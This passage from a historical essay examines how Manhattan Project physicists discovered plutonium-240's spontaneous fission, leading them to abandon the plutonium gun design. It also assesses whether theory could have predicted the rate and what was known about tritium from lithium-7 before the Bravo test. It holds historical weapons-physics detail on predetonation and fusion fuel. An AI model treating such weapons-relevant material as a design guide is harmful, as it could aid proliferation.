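Segrè's group had to count extremely rare fissions in a material that constantly emits alpha particles. They spread plutonium in a thin film on a platinum disc and put the disc in a chamber of gas between two charged plates. A particle leaving the film knocks electrons off the gas atoms, and the plates collect these electrons, which produces an electrical pulse. A fission fragment's pulse is ten to twenty times as large as an alpha particle's, so small pulses can be ignored. But several alpha particles may arrive almost together, and their combined pulse can look like that of a fission.

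*Further Investigation of Spontaneous Fission in Plutonium*, a later Los Alamos report, explains how the group dealt with this. The first chambers at Los Alamos could handle about 20 micrograms of plutonium, which emitted 2.7 million alpha particles a minute. At the limit the group had set for cyclotron plutonium in June 1943, five fissions per kilogram per second, such a sample would produce only one fission in about four months. Otto Frisch, who had helped to explain fission in 1939, suggested covering the samples with perforated metal screens to block the alpha particles that left at shallow angles and made the largest pulses. The group could then use the equivalent of about 500 micrograms, but at the same rate even this would produce only one fission every four or five days.

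Other disturbances could also register as fissions. At Berkeley the counters registered more events by day than by night because the electric lighting knocked electrons loose inside the apparatus. The group had suspected the cellos played in the next room. At Los Alamos the physicists ran everything on batteries inside closed metal boxes, and used boron to absorb slow neutrons from cosmic rays.

All this care could not reveal plutonium-240 in cyclotron plutonium, because there was hardly any there. Making plutonium-239 from uranium-238 takes one neutron, and making plutonium-240 takes a second. The amount of plutonium-239 therefore grows in proportion to the total neutron exposure, but the amount of plutonium-240 grows as the square of the exposure. For modest exposures, the share of plutonium-240 is approximately

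share ≈ ½ × σ × Φ

where σ is the cross section for capture in plutonium-239 and Φ is the number of neutrons that have passed through each unit of area. The factor of one half appears because the plutonium builds up gradually, so that on average an atom of it is present for only half of the exposure.

Cyclotron exposures were shorter and weaker than those in a reactor. According to *The Plutonium Story* (Seaborg, 1981), the sample in which Berkeley researchers first showed that plutonium-239 can fission came from uranium that had spent two days beside the cyclotron.

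Even a deliberate search with a cyclotron could miss plutonium-240. In March 1944 the Berkeley cyclotron bombarded a sample of plutonium directly, and in early May Ralph James at the Met Lab examined it for new isotopes. Seaborg (1992) reports in *Journal of Glenn T. Seaborg* that James found no evidence of any besides plutonium-238 and plutonium-239. James compared the sample's radiation with that of ordinary plutonium and did not count fissions, and the bombardment had used deuterons (the nuclei of heavy hydrogen) instead of neutrons. Segrè had received a sample from the Oak Ridge reactor a month earlier.

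That sample reached him on 5 April 1944 and fissioned about five times as often as his group had expected. On 19 May Fermi reported a separate measurement on a gram of plutonium oxide from the same reactor, which showed that plutonium-239 fails to split roughly one time in three when it absorbs a neutron. With evidence for both parts of the problem, the project's leaders agreed on 17 July to give up the plutonium gun, and Oppenheimer announced the decision at a meeting in Chicago that evening.

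Seaborg wrote in his journal that it came as "a great shock to everyone". Two days later, two leaders of the Met Lab came to tell him that the project no longer needed his purification work. They were about to explain why in confidence, but he told them he had already guessed the reason.

### The amount and the rate

Bernstein's letter corrected an obituary of Owen Chamberlain, one of Segrè's students. The obituary had said that cosmic rays caused most of the fissions the group first saw, and that the remaining rate was still too high. Bernstein replied that cosmic rays had nothing to do with the high rate in plutonium-240, and that the surprise was the amount of plutonium-240, not its tendency to fission.

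The wartime records support his account of what people expected. Seaborg thought an appreciable yield of the isotope unlikely, Szilard doubted that it would matter, and Oppenheimer knew of no process that competed with fission in uranium-235. Fermi's result means capture in plutonium-239 is about half as likely as fission, which is fifty times the 1 percent that Seaborg gave as an example of a troublesome amount.

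But this does not show that anyone knew the rate. Bernstein says that plutonium-240, like uranium-238, has a high rate of spontaneous fission. The later Los Alamos report gives 1.66 million fissions per gram each hour for plutonium-240, nearly 70,000 times the figure for uranium-238. If the two rates had been similar, even pure plutonium-240 would have fissioned only slightly faster than the limit Segrè had set for cyclotron plutonium, and the project could have ignored it. An analyst who correctly predicted that plutonium-240 would fission, but assumed the same rate as uranium-238, the one heavy isotope that physicists had measured well, would have advised Los Alamos to continue with the gun.

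Plutonium-240 also made up only a small share of the plutonium, so it would be alarming only if its fission rate was extremely high. One sample of Hanford's regular production contained about 1 percent plutonium-240, yet the sample fissioned some 900 times as fast as the limit for cyclotron plutonium.

Seaborg's report of March 1943 makes it possible to compare the two quantities with what a well-informed person thought worth worrying about:

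| Quantity | Seaborg's example of a worrying value | Measured value | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture in plutonium-239, relative to fission | 1 percent | about 50 percent | Fermi's result, reported in May 1944 |
| Half-life of plutonium-240 for spontaneous fission | under 10 billion years | about 120 billion years | After the first reactor samples |

Plutonium-240 was far more plentiful than in Seaborg's example, but its fission rate was about one-twelfth of his threshold. If he meant the two figures to go together, the real problem was about four times as bad as the case he described. With capture at only 1 percent and the true half-life, the problem would have fallen well short of his threshold. By Seaborg's standard, the unexpected amount turned a tolerable problem into a serious one, so Bernstein has a point. His letter misleads only readers who conclude that the rate was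 common knowledge.

Segrè's first result could not separate the amount of plutonium-240 from its fission rate, because a fission count depends on the two multiplied together. The physicists needed a mass spectrograph, which sorts atoms by weight, to measure the amount directly. They found that samples with different shares of plutonium-240 all implied the same rate for the pure isotope. In nineteen further samples, the share of plutonium-240 rose in step with neutron exposure, as expected for an isotope that takes two neutron captures to make.

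Engineers chose the length of the exposure, so the project knew it at least roughly once it had planned the reactors. The chance of capture had to be measured, which was hard while plutonium was so scarce. Fermi used a gram of plutonium oxide for his measurement. When the Met Lab received its first 1.5 milligrams of plutonium from Oak Ridge on 1 January 1944, Seaborg noted that this almost equaled everything the cyclotrons had ever made.

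The fission rate might have been easier to anticipate by experiment. The later report describes measurements on plutonium-238, which can be made in a cyclotron and, like plutonium-240, has an even number of particles. Three samples, together containing less than a tenth of a microgram, produced 144 fissions and implied a rate several times higher than that of plutonium-240. The chambers of 1943 could probably have handled such samples. The result would have shown that an even-numbered isotope of plutonium can fission hundreds of thousands of times faster than uranium-238, though it would not have given the rate for plutonium-240.

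The Berkeley chemists had looked for fission in plutonium-238 by April 1942, in the search that Seaborg reported to Wheeler. The search evidently didn't settle the matter, because a year later Seaborg still wrote "if" when he discussed a high fission rate in plutonium-240. A sharper analyst might have seen that the search was the experiment to repeat with a better counter. That would have been a real contribution from reasoning, but the experiment would still have needed a cyclotron and several weeks of counting.

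### The hedge, and whether to have hedged more

Los Alamos took predetonation into account in 1943. Oppenheimer gave priority to the gun design because it had the fewest unknowns, but he also set up a small group under Seth Neddermeyer to study implosion. According to the official history, the first advantage anyone saw in implosion was its speed, which mattered especially for plutonium because the physicists expected it to emit many neutrons. At that stage they were thinking mostly of neutrons from light impurities. This backup was therefore useful against plutonium-240, although Oppenheimer had not set it up for that purpose.

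For the first six months implosion was only a standby. Its status changed in the autumn for a different reason. New calculations suggested that a powerful implosion would make a better weapon as well as a faster one, and on 28 October 1943 the governing board decided to push the program. According to the *Technical Review to August 1944*, implosion had the same priority as the gun by the end of the year, and its facilities had grown greatly by April 1944. When Segrè's sample arrived, the laboratory already had a substantial implosion program, thanks partly to foresight about neutrons in general and partly to luck.

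In the summer the laboratory moved implosion work from the division that had been building guns to two new divisions. The only other way to save plutonium as a bomb material was to separate the two isotopes, which would have required another huge plant and more time than the project had. The official history calls implosion "the only real hope, and from current evidence a not very good one". Samuel Allison, the director of the Met Lab, wrote on 28 July that if implosion failed, the military usefulness of plutonium would be doubtful. His laboratory became more interested in uranium-233 as a fallback.

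Given the evidence available in 1943, it would have been a poor decision for the project to listen to Seaborg and drop the gun. The gun looked likely to work, implosion looked very difficult, and the case against the gun rested on an isotope that nobody had detected. Even Seaborg, the main proponent of that case, thought the isotope was unlikely to form in quantity.

Plutonium-240 was also one of many plausible threats to the bomb, and Los Alamos could not have reorganized itself around each one and still made progress. When the laboratory opened, physicists had not yet confirmed that plutonium releases enough neutrons when it splits, that fast fission releases as many as slow fission, or that the neutrons come out quickly enough. A bad result on any of these could have ruined the bomb, but all of them turned out well. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF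 Data* reports that uncertainties in the nuclear data at the start of the project were often more than 25 to 50 percent.

A more modest response would have been to expand the implosion work sooner. Seven months passed between Seaborg's report and the decision of October 1943, and an earlier start might have revealed some of the difficulties sooner. It might not have saved the whole seven months, because the laboratory was new and short of people, and redirecting them took time even after the board had decided. The official history acknowledges that the staff were slow to see what implosion offered and had at first relied too heavily on purification rather than faster assembly, partly because the chemists "were able to accomplish difficult things". By August 1944 the chemists had nearly reached a standard of purity that the project no longer needed.

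The best use of the warning would have been to test it earlier. Segrè received his reactor sample three months after the Met Lab received its first shipment, even though his chambers needed less than a milligram. The earliest reactor plutonium had probably had too little neutron exposure to give a clear answer, but putting it back in a reactor could have solved this. Los Alamos later studied plutonium that had been irradiated a second time in the Oak Ridge reactor. One such sample, with only about 0.12 percent plutonium-240, fissioned more than a hundred times as fast as the limit for cyclotron plutonium.

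Someone who took Seaborg's warning seriously could have asked for that experiment, using plutonium from a cyclotron, as soon as the reactor started in November 1943. The answer might have come by early spring, a few weeks or months earlier than it did. It could hardly have come much sooner, because before November 1943 the project had no reactor powerful enough to make a useful amount of the isotope.

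## Whether theory could have supplied the fission rate

Physicists could hardly have measured plutonium-240's fission rate much before the spring of 1944, but perhaps they could have calculated it. They already had a theory of fission, and John Wheeler, who had helped devise it, worked on the project. The theory explained why a heavy nucleus can split on its own. Predicting how often it does so is much harder, because the rate is extremely sensitive to details that physicists could only estimate.

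### The nucleus as a drop of liquid

The theory treats a nucleus as a drop of liquid. *On Wheeler and fission* (Reed, 2009) traces this idea to the physicist George Gamow in 1928, a decade before anyone knew of fission. Surface tension pulls a water drop into a sphere, the shape with the least surface area. The short-range attraction between protons and neutrons does the same for a nucleus. But the protons also repel each other electrically, which favors a longer shape that keeps them further apart.

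In *The Mechanism of Nuclear Fission*, Bohr and Wheeler (1939) calculated the balance between surface tension and electrical repulsion in a nucleus. Stretching a nucleus slightly takes energy, because its surface energy rises by more than its electrical energy falls. If it stretches far enough, the repulsion splits it in two, which in uranium releases about 200 MeV. The fission barrier is the least extra energy the nucleus needs to reach the shape beyond which it splits.

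The height of the barrier depends mainly on the ratio Z²/A, where Z is the number of protons in the nucleus and A is the total number of protons and neutrons. The electrical energy of a spherical nucleus is proportional to Z²/A^(1/3) and its surface energy to A^(2/3), so the first divided by the second is proportional to Z²/A. The larger this ratio, the lower the barrier, and above some limit there is no barrier.

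Bohr and Wheeler first estimated the limit from the measured masses of nuclei, and found it to be 17 percent above the value for uranium-238. They rightly warned that this figure was unreliable. In their formula it gives a barrier of only about 1 MeV, so low that by their own method of estimating lifetimes all the uranium in the world would have split within seconds. They got a better value from experiments. Uranium's response to neutrons implied a barrier of about 6 MeV for uranium-239, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, and this put the limit at 47.8, or 34 percent above the value for uranium-238. Even in 1939, the theory gave sensible answers only after they had adjusted it to fit measurements of fission.

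### Why small errors matter so much

Without the 6 MeV it needs to get over the barrier, a nucleus can split only by passing through it, which physicists call tunneling. For a barrier shaped like an upside-down parabola, the chance of success on each attempt is approximately

P ≈ exp(−2πB / ħω)

where B is the height of the barrier and ħω, the curvature energy, describes how sharply the barrier curves at its top. A thin barrier has a large curvature energy and is easier to tunnel through. The half-life is then ln 2 divided by P and by the number of attempts per second. Sánchez-Fernández, Ryssens and Goriely (2026), in *Large-scale fission properties with BSkG3 I*, use the customary figure of about 2.4 × 10²⁰ attempts per second.

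The fission rate depends exponentially on the barrier height, so a modest error in the height becomes a huge error in the rate. If the curvature energy is 0.5 MeV, an error of 1 MeV in the height changes the exponent by 2π × 1/0.5, or about 12.6, which changes the rate by a factor of about 300,000.

| Error in barrier height | Change in exponent | Resulting error in the fission rate |
|---|---|---|
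| 0.1 MeV | 1.3 | about 3.5-fold |
| 0.3 MeV | 3.8 | about 40-fold |
| 1 MeV | 12.6 | about 300,000-fold |

The width of the barrier matters just as much. If a barrier is 6 MeV high, reducing the curvature energy from 0.5 to 0.4 MeV makes the half-life about 150 million times longer.

Real barriers are more complicated than a parabola, and those of uranium and plutonium have two humps. Even with the whole shape of the barrier calculated, Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues also find that 1 MeV can change a half-life by more than five orders of magnitude. Knowing the exact height would not be enough, either. *Spontaneous fission half-lives for heavy and super-heavy nuclei from phenomenological models* (Xie, Wang and Ren, 2025) gives the example of uranium-236 and curium-246, which both have barriers of about 6 MeV but half-lives that differ by up to nine orders of magnitude.

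### The 1939 estimate and the 1940 measurement

Bohr and Wheeler thought that calculating an accurate lifetime would require "a very complicated mathematical problem", so they made a rough estimate. They imagined every particle in the nucleus moving in a straight line toward one of the two fragments, and assumed that the energy shortfall along the way was about equal to the height of the barrier, E. The exponent then becomes √(2ME) × α/ħ, where M is the mass of the nucleus, α is the distance by which the fragments separate while tunneling, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. They took α to be 1.3 × 10⁻¹² centimeters, which is between the radius and the diameter of the nucleus.

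With these numbers the exponent is about 116. Multiplying e^116 by a basic time of 10⁻²¹ seconds gives 10³⁰ seconds, or 10²² years. Bohr and Wheeler concluded that uranium's chance of splitting by itself was negligible, because it emits alpha particles far sooner.

They had rounded their inputs, as is normal for such an estimate, taking 6 MeV as 10⁻⁵ erg instead of 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ and ħ as 10⁻²⁷ instead of 1.05 × 10⁻²⁷. With unrounded inputs, the same calculation has an exponent of about 108 and gives about 2 × 10¹⁸ years, so rounding by a few percent had made their answer more than 5,000 times too long even by their own theory.

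The following year, Konstantin Petrzhak and Georgy Flerov measured the rate. Their conference report, published in English as *Spontaneous fission of uranium* (Petrzhak and Flerov, 1993), starts from the prediction of 10²² years. They point out that this prediction depends on an assumed barrier width, which only an experiment could check.

The two men coated 15 metal plates with uranium oxide and looked for the large electrical pulses that fission fragments produce. They counted about six pulses an hour, and 25 to 30 with a bigger chamber. To rule out other causes, they ran the chamber without uranium for five hours and saw no pulses. They also repeated the experiment 50 meters underground in a Moscow subway station, where cosmic rays are at least 40 times weaker, and the rate did not noticeably change.

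Petrzhak and Flerov's final half-life for uranium was (4 ± 1) × 10¹⁶ years, about 250,000 times shorter than the prediction. The modern value for uranium-238 is about 8.2 × 10¹⁵ years, so their result was about five times too long, well outside its stated error. Even so, this first, crude measurement was far more accurate than the estimate by two leading theorists.

The theory could be good and still get the rate badly wrong, because a small error in the exponent produces a large error in the rate. An 11 percent error in the exponent, which would be excellent in most rough calculations, accounts for the whole difference between the prediction and the Soviet measurement.

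### Extrapolating to plutonium-240

A gram of any isotope undergoes N × ln 2 / T spontaneous fissions per second, where N is the number of atoms in the gram and T is the half-life in seconds. Modern half-lives give:

| | Uranium-238 | Plutonium-240 |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life for spontaneous fission | 8.2 × 10¹⁵ years | 1.15 × 10¹¹ years |
| Atoms in a gram | 2.53 × 10²¹ | 2.51 × 10²¹ |
| Fissions per gram per second | about 0.007 | about 480 |

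A kilogram of plutonium with 1 percent plutonium-240 contains ten grams of that isotope, which produce about 4,800 fissions per second. That is almost a thousand times the limit of five fissions per second per kilogram that Segrè's group had set for cyclotron plutonium in June 1943. One part plutonium-240 in 100,000 would be enough to match that limit.

An ideal analyst in 1943 would have had to predict the figure of 480 from very little evidence. Uranium was the only element in which anyone had reliably observed spontaneous fission, and published work hadn't established which isotope was responsible. Petrzhak and Flerov calculated that the half-life was 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ years if the source was uranium-238, but only 10¹² to 10¹³ years if it was the rare uranium-234. They suspected one of the lighter isotopes, partly because of the known dependence of stability on Z and A. A lighter isotope of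 uranium has a larger Z²/A, so the liquid-drop theory gives it a lower fission barrier. Segrè's group counted fissions in separated isotopes and found that the source was in fact uranium-238.

Suppose the analyst knew this and used Bohr and Wheeler's theory to extrapolate. Their formula gives a barrier of about 5.7 MeV for uranium-238 and 4.2 MeV for plutonium-240. If the analyst scales their lifetime estimate to match the Soviet measurement for uranium, and assumes the same tunneling distance for both nuclei, the spontaneous-fission half-life of plutonium-240 comes out at about 20 billion years. The true value is about 115 billion years, so the analyst could have come within a factor of six in 1943, and the calculated fission rate would have alarmed Los Alamos.

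The same calculation fails badly for plutonium-239, so it is weaker evidence for missing reasoning than it seems. Plutonium-239 has a slightly larger Z²/A, so it should have a lower barrier and fission faster, at around 20,000 times per gram each second. Segrè's upper limit for cyclotron plutonium, which was nearly all plutonium-239, was 0.005, so the prediction is too high by a factor of at least four million. An analyst who had made it before Segrè's measurements would have told the project that even pure plutonium-239 was hopeless for a gun. Once the measurements were available, the mismatch would have been good reason to distrust the method.

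The close agreement for plutonium-240 was also partly luck. The formula gives curium-246 a barrier of about 3.5 MeV, but the actual barrier is around 6 MeV. Barriers fall much less from uranium to curium than the drop model predicts, because the model leaves out the energy levels that protons and neutrons occupy, somewhat as electrons do in atoms.

The analyst lacked two facts that later measurements supplied. One is that spontaneous-fission half-lives generally fall steeply as Z²/A rises among nuclei with even numbers of both protons and neutrons. Physicists recognized this trend after the war, when they had measured enough isotopes to plot it. A later Soviet review, *Spontaneous Nuclear Fission*, describes such plots as well known. The trend would have suggested a high fission rate in plutonium-240.

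Nuclei with an odd number of protons or neutrons usually fission much more slowly than their even neighbors. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the unpaired particle. As the nucleus stretches, its energy levels shift and cross, and paired particles can move to the level that has become lower. An unpaired particle generally can't, because it would have to change its spin or another conserved property, so the nucleus faces a higher barrier. Plutonium-239 has an odd number of neutrons, so its low fission rate didn't guarantee that plutonium-240 would also have a low rate.

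An exceptionally good analyst might have guessed plutonium-240's high fission rate from the failure of the drop model. The model predicted that plutonium would fission far more often than uranium, but plutonium-239 did not. Either the model was wrong about plutonium in general, or something was suppressing fission in plutonium-239 in particular. Physicists already knew that pairing affects how tightly nuclei are bound, and Bohr and Wheeler's paper includes a term for it. The odd isotope uranium-235 also fissions much less often than uranium-238, contrary to the drop model. If pairing was the explanation, fission would not be suppressed in plutonium-240, because it is an even isotope.

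Seaborg may have reasoned along these lines when he warned Szilard about plutonium-240, but the evidence fits the other explanation too. The theory helps explain why Bernstein could write that high fission rates were not unexpected, since it gave physicists a reason to expect them in plutonium. But it gave them no reliable way to tell which isotopes would have high rates.

### Whether a yes or no would have been enough

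Los Alamos only needed to know whether plutonium-240 fissioned spontaneously often enough to be harmful, and a rough estimate might have been enough. Segrè's limit for cyclotron plutonium can serve as a cautious standard of what was harmless. In plutonium with 1 percent plutonium-240, the isotope's own contribution would stay within that limit only if its spontaneous-fission half-life were more than about 10¹⁴ years. The true half-life is about a thousand times shorter, so an estimate could have been several hundred times too long and still given the right answer.

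The liquid-drop estimate of 20 billion years is even further from the line, by a factor of more than 5,000. But its exponent is about 89, so a 10 percent error in the exponent changes the half-life by a factor of about 7,500. The plausible range runs from a few million years, which would be disastrous, to slightly more than 10¹⁴ years, which would be harmless. An error that large was plausible because nobody had measured the distance α for any nucleus, and the calculation had been off by much more for plutonium-239.

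The answer also depends on the amount of plutonium-240, which the liquid-drop estimate does not provide. Even a half-life of 20 billion years would have looked tolerable if there had been as little of the isotope as in Seaborg's example of March 1943.

The defense of rough estimates is therefore partly right. The estimate was good enough for deciding whether to look for a problem, since it gave a much better reason for concern than the possibility that an unmeasured isotope might fission. But it was far too weak to justify abandoning the gun without a measurement.

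### How accurate theory is today

More than 80 years after Bohr and Wheeler, physicists still can't calculate the fission of a heavy nucleus directly from the forces between its particles, even with supercomputers. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues say such calculations are not feasible even for the structure of heavy nuclei, let alone for how they split. The best models instead use a simplified description of the forces, with adjustable numbers that physicists fit to measurements.

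In their own model, BSkG3, for example, they calculate how the energy of each of nearly 3,300 nuclei changes as the nucleus stretches, flattens and becomes lopsided. They then search for the route through these shapes that makes tunneling most likely. They also calculate the nucleus's inertia, meaning its resistance to changing shape, which affects tunneling the way mass does.

BSkG3 reproduces the known half-lives of 107 nuclei to within about three orders of magnitude, which is better than its closest rivals. These half-lives range from tiny fractions of a second to far longer than the age of the universe. *Accurate spontaneous fission half-lives from a microscopic large-scale nuclear structure model* (2025) introduced the predictions, and the group has since corrected that paper.

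The group fitted BSkG3 to measured masses and radii, but not to measured half-lives. It also fitted the model to the heights of 45 fission barriers that physicists had inferred from experiments on uranium, plutonium and similar elements. So even the best modern theory relies partly on fission experiments, as Bohr and Wheeler's did. BSkG3 matches the 45 barriers with a typical error of 0.33 MeV, which corresponds to a roughly 60-fold error in the rate under the parabolic formula.

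Models can agree about the barrier and still disagree wildly about the half-life. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues compared BSkG3 with another respected model, D1M, on three isotopes of uranium. The barriers were similar, but D1M gave a higher inertia:

| Isotope | BSkG3 half-life (seconds) | D1M half-life (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-234 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10³⁹ | about 10¹⁵ |
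| Uranium-236 | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10³⁴ | about 3 × 10⁹ |
| Uranium-238 | 9.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | about 1,000 |

The measured spontaneous-fission half-life of uranium-238 is about 2.6 × 10²³ seconds, so the half-life calculated with BSkG3 is too long by a factor of nearly 40, and the one calculated with D1M by a factor of nearly 40,000.

Technical choices also affect the calculated half-life. When the group tested its search for the best route on plutonium-240, some settings changed the exponent enough to alter the half-life more than 50-fold, although the physics stayed the same. The group then chose settings that gave stable results. For heavier elements, *Impact of perturbative tensor interactions on the spontaneous fission half-lives of superheavy nuclei* (2026) describes a model that gives half-lives much too long for seaborgium and hassium. Adding a tensor term, a part of the nuclear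 force that depends on how the particles' spins are oriented, makes them too short.

Formulas fitted directly to half-lives are more accurate for nuclei already measured. Xie and colleagues fitted one to 79 known half-lives, with an average error of 0.8 orders of magnitude, or about sixfold. They calculated this error on the same nuclei they had used for the fit, so it is a better measure of how well the formula summarizes the data than of how well it would predict a new isotope. When they extended two earlier formulas of this kind to unmeasured isotopes, the predictions diverged widely, and one gave absurdly short half-lives for some very light isotopes of uranium.

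Machine learning has so far not removed the need for data. *Neural Network Emulation of Spontaneous Fission* (2023) describes neural networks trained to imitate the slow calculations of a nuclear theory. The networks are much faster, and their half-lives agreed with the theory's to within a factor of a thousand over a range of more than 70 orders of magnitude. But because they were trained on the theory's results, they also reproduce any errors in it.

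In *Modernization of nuclear structure data*, a group at Sun Yat-sen University in China instead used measured data to correct existing formulas for several kinds of radioactive decay. It trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to correct the formulas' errors. The errors fell by more than half on average, and in 92.2 percent of cases the model correctly identified the main way a nucleus decays. Both figures combine all the kinds of decay, so they don't show how much the predictions for spontaneous fission improved.

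The accuracy of the main approaches compares as follows:

| Approach | Fitted to measured half-lives? | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Bohr and Wheeler, 1939 | No, but used a barrier inferred from experiments | about a millionfold for uranium-238, by the modern value |
| BSkG3, Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues, 2026 | No, but fitted to masses, radii and barriers | about a thousandfold across 107 nuclei |
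| Formula of Xie and colleagues, 2025 | Yes, to 79 of them | about sixfold on average for the same nuclei |

A typical error of a thousandfold is about as large as the margin Los Alamos had for a yes-or-no answer. BSkG3's typical error is smaller than that for elements near plutonium. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues report that for elements up to curium it is also smaller than a competing model's, which is about 280-fold. If physicists had never measured the fission rate of plutonium-240, a modern theorist could therefore correctly say that it was probably high enough to cause trouble, but would still want to measure a sample before giving up a bomb design.

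Better computing should reduce the remaining errors. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues limited the number of shapes they considered partly because their computers couldn't handle a fuller search, and they expect that including more properties of the nucleus could change some half-lives dramatically. An analyst with unlimited computing power might do much better with the data we have now. But in 1943 that analyst would have lacked most of those data. BSkG3 draws on more than 2,400 measured masses and on decades of fission experiments, many on elements that nobody had made when Seaborg wrote his warning.

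## What was known about lithium-7 before the Bravo test

Almost twenty years before Bravo, physicists could have worked out that lithium-7 can make tritium. They learned how much it makes only in the months after the test, when Los Alamos got a good answer quickly and with modest equipment. That speed suggests that an analyst would have had a better chance with lithium-7 than with plutonium-240.

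### The clues that it could happen

A reaction absorbs energy if its products are heavier than what went into it, so three masses are enough to calculate the cost of splitting lithium-7 into helium-4 and tritium. In atomic mass units, each equivalent to 931.5 MeV, the modern values give

4.00260 + 3.01605 − 7.01600 = 0.00265 units, or 2.47 MeV

A neutron needs slightly more than this, about 2.8 MeV, because some of its energy goes into moving the nucleus. Neutrons from deuterium-tritium fusion carry 14 MeV, about five times as much.

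Accurate enough atomic masses had been in print since the 1930s. Oliphant (1936), in *Masses of Light Atoms*, thought it improbable that his values were wrong by more than 0.0003 units, or about 0.3 MeV. Even if all three masses were off by that much in the least favorable direction, splitting lithium-7 would require less than 3.5 MeV.

By 1951, the energy needed to split lithium-7 into helium-4 and tritium could be calculated to within 0.01 MeV. The reaction energies that Li, Whaling and colleagues (1951) compiled in *Masses of Light Nuclei from Nuclear Disintegration Energies* imply that removing a neutron from lithium-7 takes 7.245 MeV and leaves lithium-6. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron and splits into helium-4 and tritium, it releases 4.780 MeV. The difference is 2.465 MeV.

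A reaction can be energetically possible and still be rare. The Los Alamos physicist R. G. Thomas listed nine reactions that a 14 MeV neutron has enough energy to cause in lithium-7. In *Determination of the 14-MeV Li7(n,n'a)T Cross Section* (1954), Thomas estimated that six of them have a combined cross section of only about 10 mb. The mass calculation alone could not have shown that tritium breeding was more common than those six.

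The energy levels of lithium-7, the fixed amounts of extra energy that the nucleus can hold, were a better clue. If a neutron bounces off and leaves the nucleus with between 2.47 and 7.25 MeV of extra energy, the nucleus has only enough to emit a gamma ray or split into helium-4 and tritium. Thomas cites experiments from 1951 and 1952 in which protons striking lithium-7 often raised it to levels near 4.6 and 6.6 MeV. Nuclei at the 4.6 MeV level rarely emitted a gamma ray, so they had to be splitting, and in 1952 two physicists reported seeing the resulting tritium.

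*Energy levels of 7Li* (1959), a later table from the Triangle Universities Nuclear Laboratory, also shows both levels decaying into tritium and helium-4. A companion table, *Levels of 7Li (MeV) from 7Li(γ, t)4He and 7Li(γ, n)6Li*, includes experiments from 1953 in which gamma rays split lithium-7 into the same two nuclei.

Protons and neutrons feel nearly the same nuclear force, so anyone who read these papers together could infer that fast neutrons would also excite lithium-7 and make it split. Bates and Chadwick therefore say, based on a 1952 review of light nuclei, that by 1954 physicists should have expected lithium-7 to produce tritium. Each step of the argument is easy, and the evidence was in ordinary journals. Yet when Bates and Chadwick searched the literature of the time, they found no report from before March 1954 of neutrons making tritium this way.

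### Two decades of work on the other isotope

Physicists had been studying tritium from lithium since January 1935, when James Chadwick and Maurice Goldhaber reported that neutrons split lithium-6 into helium-4 and tritium. Two years later Hans Bethe gave the reaction's cross section for slow neutrons as 900 barns, within about 4 percent of the modern value. By 1942 Americans considering a hydrogen bomb were interested in lithium-6, at first mainly for the energy the reaction releases and soon, it seems, for the tritium as well.

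In 1944 Los Alamos measured how lithium responds to neutrons of up to 0.8 MeV. The samples were natural lithium, which is mostly lithium-7, but these neutrons were far too slow to split that isotope. All the tritium came from lithium-6, so even careful analysis of the data could not have shown what lithium-7 does at higher energies.

Lithium-7 gives off neutrons when protons strike it, and by 1949 physicists valued it as a source of neutrons with nearly uniform energy. They had little reason to fire fast neutrons at it. Bates and Chadwick find no significant interest in how either lithium isotope responds to 14 MeV neutrons until 1953. They think one reason was a shortage of sources, since making such neutrons requires tritium.

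Los Alamos did have a source of 14 MeV neutrons, and by 1952 its physicists had published lithium's total cross section at that energy, 1,450 mb. This number would have allowed a rough estimate of tritium production. The size of a nucleus limits how often a fast neutron can hit it, whereas a spontaneous fission rate depends on tunneling and can vary by dozens of orders of magnitude. The simplest theory treats the nucleus as a black disc that absorbs whatever strikes it, and implies that half the total is elastic scattering, in which the neutron bounces off without changing the nucleus internally. The other half, about 725 mb, would have to cover all other reactions, including those that produce tritium.

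The measured cross-section for everything else is about 400 millibarns, so a very crude theory would have been wrong by less than a factor of two. An analyst who also knew the energy levels might have guessed that tritium production accounted for a large part of it. But the theory gives only an upper limit for any single reaction, and the guess could easily have been several times too high.

In September 1953 Los Alamos made a much more useful measurement. Holt (1953) describes the experiment, which Thomas credits to F. L. Ribe. The experimenters surrounded a source of 14 MeV neutrons with a shell of lithium and measured how many neutrons came through with at least 12 MeV. For lithium-7, the cross section for a neutron to drop below 12 MeV or disappear was 590 ± 150 mb.

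The report also contains an "audit" of the neutrons for lithium-6, which adds up the known reactions and accounts for all but 90 of the 1,370 mb in the total. It has no such audit for lithium-7, although it presents the measurements of the two isotopes side by side. Physicists had measured more of the individual reactions for lithium-6, which made them easier to reconcile with the total. But an audit of lithium-7 would have left several hundred millibarns unaccounted for, and tritium breeding was the obvious candidate to explain them.

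### A measurement that missed most of the tritium

Glenn Frye of Los Alamos was the first to report tritium from lithium-7 struck by 14 MeV neutrons. He submitted his paper in November 1953, and it appeared on 1 March 1954, the day of the test. Bates and Chadwick give his estimate of the cross section as 50 mb, about a sixth of the modern value, and note that it covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen.

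Frye had recorded the tracks of tritium nuclei in photographic emulsion. Thomas explains that this method missed nuclei with less than about 2.7 MeV of energy. The ones it detected came from a process in which a fast tritium nucleus flies out first, leaving helium-5, which immediately breaks up into helium-4 and a neutron.

Tritium from the excited levels is slower. A lithium-7 nucleus in the 4.6 MeV level has only 2.1 MeV for its fragments when it splits. The tritium, being the lighter fragment, takes four-sevenths of this, or 1.2 MeV. From the 6.6 MeV level it gets about 2.3 MeV. The recoil of the original nucleus would push some of these fragments above Frye's limit, but he would have missed much of the tritium made this way. A careful reader could have done this calculation in early 1954 and concluded that 50 mb was a minimum.

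Some published measurements appeared to support a low figure. In *The Li7(n,t) Reaction*, Macklin and Banta (1954) collected tritium directly from lithium-7 samples at Oak Ridge and measured 72 ± 18 mb in a reactor and 30 ± 20 mb with a polonium-beryllium source. Most of the neutrons in these experiments had much less than 14 MeV, and Thomas considered the results doubtful, partly because they conflicted with a preliminary measurement by his colleague Marvin Wyman. But all the attempts to detect the tritium that were published by mid-1954 gave tens of millibarns. Even an analyst who had read everything would have been wrong by a large factor if they took the best available number without considering what each experiment could detect.

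### Thomas's subtraction

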